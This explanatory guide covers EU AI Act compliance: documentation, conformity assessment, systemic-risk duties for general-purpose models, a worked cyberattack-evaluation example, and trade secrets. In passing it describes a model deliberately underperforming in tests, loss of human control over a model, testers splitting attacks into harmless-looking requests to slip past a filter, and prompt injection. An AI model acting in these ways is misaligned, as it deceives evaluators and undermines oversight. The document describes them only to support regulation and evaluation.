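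Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by a notified body for ten years after the system goes on the market. Member states decide how the documents remain available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes before then.

"Placing on the market" means the first time a system becomes available in the EU, so on a literal reading the ten years could run out while customers are still buying the product. A cautious provider would count from the release of the last version. It should also keep every earlier copy of the file. If it overwrites the file with each update, it will have no record of version 3.2 when an applicant complains about a decision that version 3.2 influenced.

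Logs fall under a different rule, Article 12, which requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime so that people can identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system works. For the hiring tool, a useful log entry would contain the time, the tool's version, a code for the application, its rank and whether a reviewer changed it. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, for which logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

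The provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months seems short for recruitment, where a rejected applicant may take longer to bring a claim. But the logs concern identifiable people, so data protection law limits how long the company can keep them. The company might keep full logs for as long as a claim is realistic and only statistics after that. Without the full logs, an official investigating in the third year would have the test reports but no record of how the tool treated a particular applicant.

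### The provider's own check and the notified body

Before selling the system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment. *Annex VI* (Future of Life Institute) describes the simpler route, internal control. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets Article 17, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. The last step is easy to neglect because the people who wrote the documentation tend to assume it is accurate. A company of any size could have someone from another team do it.

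In the other route, a notified body assesses compliance. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the provider to apply for an assessment of its quality management system and technical documentation, and to declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body. The notified body then examines the documentation and can demand more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. If the system complies, the body issues a certificate. If the body refuses a certificate because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits and assesses any change that could affect compliance.

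The route depends on the type of system, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* and, for Annex I products, the amended text in the Omnibus:

| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometric ones, such as recruitment tools | Provider's own check |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider chooses either route |
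| Other biometric systems in Annex III | Notified body |
| Products such as lifts and medical devices (Section A of Annex I) | Procedure in the product law, extended to the AI Act's requirements and the quality management system |
| Systems that fall under both Annex III and Section A of Annex I | Procedure in the product law |

For biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. If a system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for it but has a notified body carry it out, and the provider pays.

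Late standards could therefore push biometric companies into the slower notified-body route. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several are not due until April 2027. ACT (2026), an industry group that lobbies for lighter rules on behalf of small technology companies, warns that there are too few notified bodies for the coming demand. The concern is still plausible, and a biometric company that waits until autumn 2027 to look for a notified body may not get its certificate by December. Recruitment tools do not need a notified body for now, though the Commission can extend that route to other Annex III systems.

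A substantial modification requires a new assessment. This means a change that alters the system's intended purpose, or one that affects compliance and that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment. Under Annex IV, providers can use the file to describe future changes and how the system will stay compliant through them. The hiring company could write that it will retrain the model every three months on new applications from the same kinds of employers, and that each version must pass the same tests before release. Using the tool to choose people for redundancy would fall outside that plan. The Commission is planning guidelines on substantial modification, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of a Commission text. These may clarify the borderline cases.

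### The simplified form and the cost of compliance

Small and medium-sized companies may provide the Annex IV information in simplified form, and the Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps. ACT puts the limits for a small mid-cap at 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. When it proposed the change, the Commission expected its measures for small mid-caps to help another 8,250 companies.

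A company that chooses the simplified manner must use a form that the Commission "shall establish". Article 11 sets no deadline for the form, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to be publicly available. Until it is, a small provider should assume that it needs the full file. Documentation that uses the form must still demonstrate compliance. Notified bodies have to accept the form, but this helps the hiring company little, because it does not need a notified body.

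Small companies can also simplify parts of their quality management system if they have no partner or linked enterprises. The amended Article 63 does not extend this to small mid-caps, which have to rely on the general rule of proportionality. The details again depend on guidelines from the Commission.

Estimates of the cost differ widely. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional costs per system for certain high-risk systems. ACT refers to Commission impact assessments that put compliance for a single high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros. Both figures are second-hand, and neither isolates the cost of the documentation. They may also measure different costs, since a company that already has a quality management system pays only for the extra work on each new product, while a start-up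 has to build the whole system for its first product. The hiring company would do better to estimate its own hours than to budget from either figure.

It is too early to measure how complete technical documentation is in practice. Providers of Annex III systems do not need it until December 2027, and even then they don't have to publish it, so researchers will depend on what authorities report or companies choose to disclose.

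### Signs of a weak file

The version number is the first thing to compare. If the company sells version 3.4 and the latest test report covers version 3.2, the file describes a product that customers no longer use. The gap may be harmless if the changes were small, but then the list of changes should describe them and explain why the old results still hold. Release notes are a useful cross-check because companies write them for customers and seldom edit them for assessors.

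Dates can also show whether a team documented its work as it went along. If every design rationale and datasheet dates from the same week before launch, rather than from various points over several months, somebody probably reconstructed the reasons afterwards. Those reasons may still be correct, but they are weaker evidence of how the company made its decisions, and the assessor should ask for emails or meeting notes from when the decisions were made.

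Other weaknesses appear when an assessor follows one risk through the whole file. The risk entry for career breaks should lead to a design choice, a test result, a sentence in the instructions and a line in the monitoring plan. In a weak file, some of these are missing or inconsistent. For instance, the entry may rely on human reviewers when the instructions don't include a step for the customer to appoint any. The accuracy figure in the instructions may also be higher than the one in the test report, because the marketing department took it from an earlier test on easier data.

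The length of technical documentation is a poor guide to its quality. A provider can write 400 general pages about responsible AI and leave out the error rate for older applicants. An assessor with little time could pick the most serious risk and ask the provider to point to the evidence for it. If the staff who maintain the documentation need a week to find that evidence, they probably don't use the documentation themselves.

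## Managing and reporting systemic risk in general-purpose models

Suppose the hiring tool runs on a large language model that another company developed. If the model is among the most capable, the AI Act requires that company to look for systemic risks. Under Article 3, a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products that use the model. A hiring tool that denies 20 people a year a fair chance at a job falls far short of this definition, but a model that helps criminals shut down hospitals might meet it.

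### The four duties in Article 55

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a reprint of the law, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay
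- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

Article 55 is much shorter than Article 9. It doesn't require the provider to set test limits in advance or to try design changes before relying on warnings, and it sets no standard for how much systemic risk is too much. The Code of Practice fills most of these gaps for the companies that sign it.

The duty to assess and mitigate risks covers developing a model as well as selling and using it. The work therefore starts long before release, since someone could steal an unfinished model from the company's servers.

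### The documentation every model provider keeps

Nearly all providers of general-purpose models must keep a file on their model, and providers of models with systemic risk must add to it. Point 1(a) of the European Commission's *Article 53* (official text as amended to July 2026) requires the provider to document the model, its training and testing, and the results of its evaluation. The provider must keep the file up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.

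artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents. Every provider describes the model's intended tasks, architecture, size and licence, how it designed and trained the model, where the data came from, and how much computation and energy the model used. Providers of models with systemic risk add their evaluation methods and results. Where applicable, they also describe their adversarial testing, the later adjustments to the model's behaviour and the way the software components fit together.

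A provider can record the general part in the Model Documentation Form in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025). Three columns of boxes on the form show whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. For example, the AI Office can obtain the number of parameters to two significant figures, such as 73 billion, while national authorities and those companies get only a range, such as 50 to 100 billion.

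The AI Office can ask for a description of the training process and the reasons for the main design choices, but customers receive neither. The form recommends only 400 words for the description and 200 for the reasons, which is enough for an outline but too little for a rival to copy the method.

The provider gives customers the information meant for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office has to request the information meant for it, state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and ask only for what it strictly needs. A national authority has to go through the AI Office. The provider must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market.

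The form does not cover the additional information on models with systemic risk. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories keep detailed descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safety measures, which the AI Office can also request. These descriptions would include the full account of how a weapons filter works.

### The Framework comes first

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out ten commitments, starting with the Framework. This is the company's standing document on how it assesses and handles systemic risk, and it applies to all of its models with systemic risk. In it, the company describes:

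- the points during development at which it will run quick tests, for instance after a certain amount of training
- the risk tiers it uses, and why they keep risk acceptable
- the safety and security measures each tier calls for
- when it expects to have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and how
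- who is responsible for what, and how it will update the Framework

The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market. The AI Office must have access to an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The Framework's forecast of future capabilities amounts to a rough product plan that a competitor would value, but the company can't remove it from the AI Office's copy.

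The company reviews the Framework at least once a year after the model's release, and sooner if something suggests that the Framework no longer works. The review covers whether the Framework suits the models expected over the next 12 months and whether the company followed it. The company has to list and explain any departures from its own rules. Each update carries a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

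A company writing its first Framework can start from a template. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an example Framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter. METR put the example in the public domain but warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code.

### Identifying and analysing systemic risks

Every signatory must assess four risks for its models:

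| Risk | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The model makes it much easier to build or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse. |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. |
| Cyber offence | The model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. |
| Harmful manipulation | The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. |

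The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Discrimination is one of the listed examples to consider. If thousands of employers use hiring tools that run on the same model, one bias could affect applicants across the EU. But the risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities. If much weaker models show the same bias, the company could argue that it isn't a systemic risk, and the makers of the hiring tools would have to control it under Article 9.

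For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. It then gathers outside information, such as research papers and past incidents, and tests the model. Next, it maps the steps that lead to the harm and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".

Testing a model for dangerous abilities differs from testing a hiring tool, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The Code calls bringing out a model's full abilities "elicitation". Testers must at least match the tools and skills of a realistic attacker, and must guard against a model that deliberately does worse in tests. They also need access to a version with the fewest safety measures, since a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it could do. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

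Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company searched early and found none. In that case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A company may also skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, which means roughly that it scores no higher on relevant tests and raises no new risk scenario. This spares a company from repeating the full assessment for a smaller version of a model it has already assessed. The standard for the earlier model is weaker if it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. Such a model can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

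### Tiers, margins and mitigations

The company next decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For the four named risks, it must use risk tiers defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached, which makes the company plan for a more dangerous model before it has one.

When it applies the tiers, the company adds a safety margin to allow for abilities that emerge after the assessment, tests that missed something, and safeguards that people may get around. The Code doesn't set the size of this margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must not proceed. It has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risk again.

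Safety mitigations limit what people can do with the model. They include cleaning the training data, filtering requests and answers, teaching the model to refuse, and giving vetted users access first. They must still work when people try to defeat them. A company that lets anyone download its model has fewer options, since users can remove a filter that runs on their own computers.

Security mitigations protect the model itself, especially its weights. The company has to defend against insiders and against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The Code lists specific measures, such as keeping a register of every stored copy, using strong encryption, and checking who has access at least every six months. The company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same purpose. It doesn't have to protect a model that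 is less capable than one anyone can already download.

### From a cyberattack test to a release decision

METR's example Framework leaves some sections for the developer to fill in, so the company, tiers and results below are invented. The company that makes the hiring tool's language model is preparing a new version and worries that criminals with little training could use it to break into hospital or local government networks.

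To measure this, its engineers build 200 simulated networks, each of which a skilled professional could break into in about a day. The score is the share of networks that the model breaks into when a tester with little training supplies only the target. The Framework sets four tiers:

| Tier | Share of networks | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 20% | Apply its usual safeguards |
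| 2 | 20% to below 50% | Add filters and refusal training against attack requests |
| 3 | 50% to below 80% | Keep the weights private, and release only if people trying to defeat the safeguards stay below 20% |
| 4 | 80% or more | Withhold the model |

The company takes the one-sided 95% upper bound of a score, as the maker of the hiring tool did, and adds nine percentage points before comparing the result with a limit. It chose nine because outside researchers with better tools had raised its previous model's score by that much in three months of work after release.

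Without safeguards, the new model breaks into 84 of the 200 networks.

| Test | Networks broken into | Upper bound | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 84 of 200 (42%) | 48% | 57% |
| First set of safeguards | 46 of 200 (23%) | 28% | 37% |
| Second set of safeguards | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 8% | 17% |

The raw score of 42% would put the model in tier 2. Adding the margin puts it in tier 3, so the company has to keep the weights private and show that its safeguards work.

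The first safeguards fail because skilled testers split each attack into small requests that look harmless individually, and the filter lets them through. The company adds a monitor that reviews a user's requests together over several days. It then repeats the test on 200 new networks, and the result is 17% including the margin, below the limit of 20%. The company decides to release the model only through its own servers. It also records what would reverse this decision, such as someone publishing a reliable way around the monitor.

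An official could still question several steps. The nine points come from experience with the model's abilities and are weak evidence of how quickly attackers will find holes in a new monitor. The testers had 20 business days, whereas criminals can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale. The Framework should also explain why help at the 20% limit would not lead to many more successful attacks, perhaps by comparing it with what the same criminals can do using models already on the market.

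### What the AI Office receives

The company reports this decision in a Model Report. Besides the justification, the margins and the conditions that would undo them, the Model Report contains:

- a description of the model, how the company developed it and how it should behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message)
- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, how the testers obtained them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
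- all safety and security mitigations, with the limitations of the safety measures
- available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow
- an outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months
- anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new architecture that makes training much cheaper

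The last two items may be worth more to a competitor than anything in the hiring tool's file. Officials can use the random samples to check whether a reported failure means that the model could not do the task, that it refused, or that the test software broke.

| What the AI Office gets | When | Redactions in its copy |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and updates | Within five business days of internal approval | None |
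| Model Report | By the day the model goes on the market | Only if national security law requires them |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of internal approval | Only if national security law requires them |
| Serious incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days | As far as other EU law requires |
| Model documentation and detailed descriptions | On request | The AI Office may ask only for what it needs |

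The permitted reasons for redacting a Framework or Model Report do not include trade secrecy, so a company has to rely on the AI Office's duty of confidentiality, which Article 55(3) explicitly extends to trade secrets. The company may redact commercial details only in the summaries that the Code sometimes requires it to publish.

A company that is not ready on release day can send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the risk landscape. The evaluation results and the description of the safeguards may therefore arrive three weeks after the public starts using the model.

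The company updates the Model Report when something undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the cause is the company's own change to the model, it has to finish the update before putting the changed version on the market. For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

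Since the first Model Report is due only at release, a company could use a powerful model internally for months before the AI Office sees a report on it. The Office would still have some warning, because the Framework contains the company's forecast of when it will pass the next tier, and the previous model's report outlines how more advanced models may differ.

### Who is responsible inside the company

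The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A company that fills them in the following way is presumed to meet the requirement, although it may choose another arrangement:

| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | The executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
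| Assurance | An internal audit function, with outside auditors as appropriate |

In the cyberattack example, the head of product owns the risk and wants to release the model. The chief risk officer, who is not responsible for launching a product, checks the assessment. The auditors examine whether the process works and report to the board, so the board does not have to rely on either executive's account. Smaller companies can use a simpler structure.

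The people in these roles also need staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer without enough computing power to rerun an evaluation has to rely on the product team's results. The Code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including that staff feel able to raise concerns and that the company does not retaliate against staff who report concerns to the authorities.

The division of roles seems to have caused some confusion. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, an October 2026 legal analysis by the European Commission, focuses on this division because it most needs clarification. The analysis compares the roles with best practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a detailed checklist.

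### Incident deadlines

The Code gives model companies much the same deadlines for first reporting a serious incident as the Act sets for high-risk systems: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. It adds a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights.

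The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. If criminals use the model to attack a power grid, the operator will notice at once, but the model company may not find out until investigators recover the criminals' conversations with the model. The Code therefore requires signatories to look for incidents, for example in police and media reports, and to tell users and customers how to report them. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough to trigger the duty to report.

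In the first report, the company describes what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. It sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report includes a root cause analysis, covering the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguard that failed. An attacker could use that analysis to repeat the incident, so the company has both security and commercial reasons to send it through a protected channel. The company keeps its incident records for at least five years.

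Some companies may hesitate to report because they fear it will count against them. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### What signing the Code changes

The Act's duties bind every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. Signing gives a company an agreed way to show that it meets them. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal of intent to adhere to the Code, and says the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories do so. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says adherence may also count in a company's favour when the Commission sets a fine.

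Signing the Code doesn't guarantee compliance with the AI Act. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and under Article 55(2) only following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory followed every step of the Code and still failed to reduce a serious risk. A company may withdraw its signature at any time.

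The April 2026 version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 companies that signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that probably have no model with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

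xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter of the Code. It supported the safety rules but called the copyright provisions an overreach, and it must now show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any part. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list of signatories, though they may not have formally refused.

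Kaplan has a point about the level of detail, since Article 55 mentions neither a risk committee nor a report every six months. But a provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must still show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission expects it to explain why those measures are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code and accounting for the gaps. The AI Office will also know less about how such a provider works, so the provider should expect more requests for information and for access to its models, and could end up disclosing more trade secrets than if it had signed.

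### Companies that set their own limits

The company in the cyberattack example chose the test, the 20% limit and the nine-point margin, and then decided that it had passed. Every signatory can do the same. The maker of the hiring tool also sets its own limit for acceptable harm, but a mistake there affects applicants at particular employers, while a mistake about cyberattacks could affect people who have never used the model. A company racing its rivals has good reason to set a limit that its next model will meet. Signatories must define a tier that the model has not reached, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because they also decide how dangerous a model in that tier would be.

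Defenders of the Code can answer that a fixed limit in law would soon be out of date. The drafters warned in July 2025 that even the Act's own threshold of 10^25 operations might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, because hundreds could exceed it within a few years. A limit on cyber capabilities would probably go out of date even faster, since both the attacks and the tests change every few months. The companies also know their models best, and the Code requires them to put their reasons in writing, bring in outside evaluators and show everything to the AI Office.

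That answer holds only if somebody at the AI Office reads the reasons critically. Unlike any company, the Office receives the unredacted Frameworks of all signatories, so it can compare them. If one company stops at a score of 50% and a rival with a similar test goes on to 80%, an official can ask the rival to explain the difference. Officials can also see from the log of changes whether a company raised a limit shortly before releasing a model that would have exceeded the old one. But comparison won't help if all the companies are too lenient, and the Code defines best practice as what these providers accept among themselves.

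This work needs skilled staff. The drafters called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They warned that the Office's specialists were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow the latest developments in AI.

Outsiders can check much less. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Safety and Security chapter goes far beyond current practice in the industry as a whole, which suggests that companies had much to change when they signed. Shortly before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported OpenAI's own account of how its safety work aligns with the Code, but a company's description of its own compliance is weak evidence.

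Scoring individual companies is difficult because the public sees at most an edited version of each Framework. A reader can still compare that version with the Code's list of required contents. A later edition of the example Framework, also from METR (2025), makes this easier by marking the requirement each part comes from. For cyberattacks, the reader could look for a measurable tier that no model has reached, the size of the margin, and a forecast of when a model will reach the next tier. If the margin is missing, the company may have removed it from the public version or may never have set one, and only the AI Office can tell which.

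## Deciding which parts of the documentation are trade secrets

A company that removes the safety margin from the public version of its Framework will probably call the margin a trade secret. Any company can use that label, but the law protects information only if it meets all three conditions in Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016):

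- The information is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with this kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The Directive takes effect through national laws, and member states may give more protection than it requires. In a Stanford working paper, Dubey (2026) argues that this leaves companies that work across borders with significant legal uncertainty. A provider that expects a dispute should therefore also check the law of the country concerned.

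### Applying the three conditions

A provider should assess each passage separately for trade secrets, because a single document usually contains both secret and ordinary information. The hiring company's file describes the tool's purpose, which is also in the sales brochure, and how engineers choose training examples, which nobody outside the company knows. Marking every page "confidential" doesn't make the tool's purpose secret, and may lead an official to doubt that the selection method is secret.

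Information can be secret even if its parts are public, because the first condition also covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of known components. If the hiring company cleans its data with five published techniques, in an order and with settings that took a year to find, a competitor could read about each technique without learning the combination.

The commercial value may be actual or potential. Recital 14 of the Directive gives the example of information whose disclosure would harm its holder's ability to compete. The recital excludes trivial information and the experience and skills that employees gain in their normal work. For example, an engineer who moves to a rival may use general knowledge of how to test hiring tools, but may not take the test data.

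Providers are most likely to fail the third condition through carelessness. If 40 contractors can open the file on a shared drive without having signed a confidentiality agreement, a court may find that the company did not take reasonable steps to keep it secret, however valuable the contents. Compliance work increases this risk because lawyers, sales staff and consultants all handle the documentation. One remedy is to put the sensitive details in an annex with a separate access list.

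The company must also be able to say exactly what the secret is. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) cites a survey of European litigation in which courts routinely rejected claims to "all company information" or "everything discussed". According to Baake's *The Goldilocks Problem*, companies with valuable and secret AI models often lose in American courts because they did not describe the secret precisely enough.

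### Nine hard cases

The last column of this table concerns a separate reason for withholding information, which is that it could help someone misuse a system.

| Item | Trade secret? | Could publication help misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, unless the company has published them | Yes |
| Source code | Usually, if the company wrote it and kept it private | Sometimes |
| Data mixture and filtering rules | Yes, but not the names of well-known public datasets | Rarely |
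| Safety-filter design | The details are, the general idea usually is not | Yes |
| Red-team prompts | A private collection is, a prompt from a published paper is not | Yes, while they still work |
| Evaluation thresholds | Usually not | Rarely |
| Evaluation results | Usually not, once the product is on sale | Sometimes |
| List of known failures | Mostly not, but failed attempts at a repair can be | Yes, if attackers can exploit the failure |
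| Existence of a review committee | No | No |

A rival with a copy of the model weights would have the finished model without paying to train it. Margoni and King cite the legal scholar Tanya Aplin's view that trade secret law presupposes information generated by humans, which could exclude weights because a training run produces them automatically. But the Directive's definition doesn't mention who or what generated the information, so this objection will probably fail. It also doesn't matter that the engineers cannot explain what the weights do. Villasenor, in *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and the Challenge of Transparency*, argues that designers should be able to hold trade secrets in algorithms they don't fully understand, as long as they can get enough information to describe the algorithm when they sue.

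Source code must meet the same conditions as any other information to be a trade secret. The AI Act's confidentiality rule mentions source code expressly, but this does not make a freely available software library a secret. Most of the hiring tool's code may come from such libraries. The company's claim would then cover the parts it wrote itself and perhaps the way it combined the code.

Margoni and King distinguish training datasets from the methods used to choose them. Anyone in the field can obtain the material in large collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A developer's rules for filtering those pages and the proportions in which it mixes its sources are much better candidates for trade secret protection. Some datasets also qualify, such as medical images that specialists labelled for the company and that it has kept confidential. Margoni and King think a rival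 with a list of datasets could only guess at the methods, since many different ways of filtering could produce a similar collection.

xAI takes a broader view of what is secret. It challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, on the ground that compliance would destroy its trade secrets. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a summary would do so, because a company can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing the filtering rule. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with xAI and have similar secrets to lose, had already published their summaries under the same law.

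The same distinction between a general description and a recipe applies to most safety filters. A rival learns nothing new from "We block requests for help with weapons", but the details of how the filter does this can qualify as a trade secret. Sometimes, though, the idea itself is the valuable part. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a new testing procedure that a competitor could rebuild after hearing only its basic premise. Reviewing a user's requests together, as the monitor in the cyberattack example does, might have been such an idea before anyone else thought of it.

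Red-team prompts are requests that testers write to make a model misbehave. A prompt copied from a published paper is not a trade secret, but a private collection of 5,000 prompts that took a team six months to write probably is. Secrecy also preserves the collection's value as a test. If the prompts became public, developers could train their models on them, and a good score would no longer show that a model was safe.

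An evaluation threshold, such as the 20% limit in the cyberattack example, is a weak candidate for trade secret protection. A rival that learns the number still doesn't know how to build the test or how to pass it. The same is true of the nine-point margin. The company could argue that a limit reveals when it will hold back a product, but the forecast in its Framework is a stronger candidate. The setting at which a filter blocks a request is a different kind of threshold because it is part of the filter's design.

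Test results are more likely to be trade secrets before the model is released. At that stage, competitors may learn from a score that the company has achieved something they thought was years away, and Hattingh notes that this fact alone can be a trade secret. After release, anyone with access can test the model, so the company has little left to protect in the overall score. The hiring company has even less to protect, since it must state the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use. Detailed results can keep their value for longer if they show which of several training methods worked best.

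A list of known failures needs sorting line by line, because it can contain both public information and trade secrets. "The tool ranks nurses too low" should appear in the instructions, where every customer can read it, so it is hardly secret. "We spent four months trying to fix this by adding synthetic applications, and it made no difference" can be a trade secret, because a competitor could use it to avoid the same four months of wasted work.

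The existence of a review committee is not a trade secret, because many companies have one, the Code of Practice recommends one, and a competitor gains nothing by knowing about it. The committee's minutes may contain trade secrets. If they do, the company can withhold those passages and still disclose that the committee exists and what it decides.

### Information that helps attackers or embarrasses the company

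A prompt that reliably gets past a weapons filter may have no commercial value, but the company should still keep it from the public because people who want to build a weapon could use it. The American state bills that Hattingh examined in 2025 listed public safety and cybersecurity as grounds for redaction alongside trade secrets, so a developer could give the real reason for a redaction. Companies elsewhere should also label each redaction with the real reason.

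The label matters because passages withheld as trade secrets need different treatment from passages withheld as dangerous. A company would not send a trade secret to a rival, but it may have good reason to warn that rival about a prompt that defeats both companies' filters. Once engineers have repaired every affected model, the prompt is harmless and the company can publish it, but the design of the repaired filter may stay valuable for years. If a company says a passage is too dangerous to publish but would not share it even with a competitor's security team, its real concern may be commercial.

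Embarrassing information can be hard to separate from trade secrets. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly downgrades 2% of applicants over 55. The company would lose customers if it published that figure, and recital 14 of the Directive treats harm to "business or financial interests" as a sign of commercial value. A broad reading of that recital would make every bad test result a trade secret.

That reading leaves out part of the recital, which also requires a legitimate interest in keeping the information confidential. It is hard to see a legitimate interest in hiding a possible breach of discrimination law from the people it affects. A practical test is whether a competitor could use the information to build a better product. A competitor might quote the 2% figure in an advertisement, but could not use it to build anything. A long table showing how each change to the model affected older applicants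 might pass the test, and the company could then withhold the table while disclosing the rate.

### Handing a secret to an authority

The Trade Secrets Directive gives companies no basis for refusing an official's request, although some treat trade secrecy as a reason to do so. Under Article 1, the Directive does not affect laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to authorities in the public interest. Under Article 3, acquiring or disclosing a secret is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it, so an official who obtains the description of a filter under the AI Act has not misappropriated it.

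The company also does not lose its trade secret by sending the description to the AI Office. The first condition is that the information is neither generally known nor readily accessible to people in the field, and sharing it with a few officials who have a duty of confidentiality does not change that. Under Recital 18, public authorities remain bound by their confidentiality duties even though they acquired the secret lawfully.

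Trade secret protection is also limited because it gives no exclusive right. A competitor that independently invents the same filter may use it. A competitor may also study a lawfully obtained product to work out how its filter works, unless a valid contract forbids this. Mondaq's *Can you keep an AI secret?* describes two newer ways to extract secrets from an AI system. Prompt injection uses crafted inputs to make a model reveal or do something it should not, and distillation trains a new model on another model's answers.

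### Exceptions and whistleblowers

Under Article 5 of the Directive, a court must dismiss a trade secret claim if the person who acquired, used or disclosed the secret did so:

- to exercise freedom of expression and information, including media freedom
- to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, for the purpose of protecting the general public interest
- as a worker informing workers' representatives, where they needed the information for their legitimate functions
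- to protect a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises

The AI Act's confidentiality rule keeps these exceptions. Article 78, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires trade secrets to be protected "except in the cases referred to in Article 5" of the Directive.

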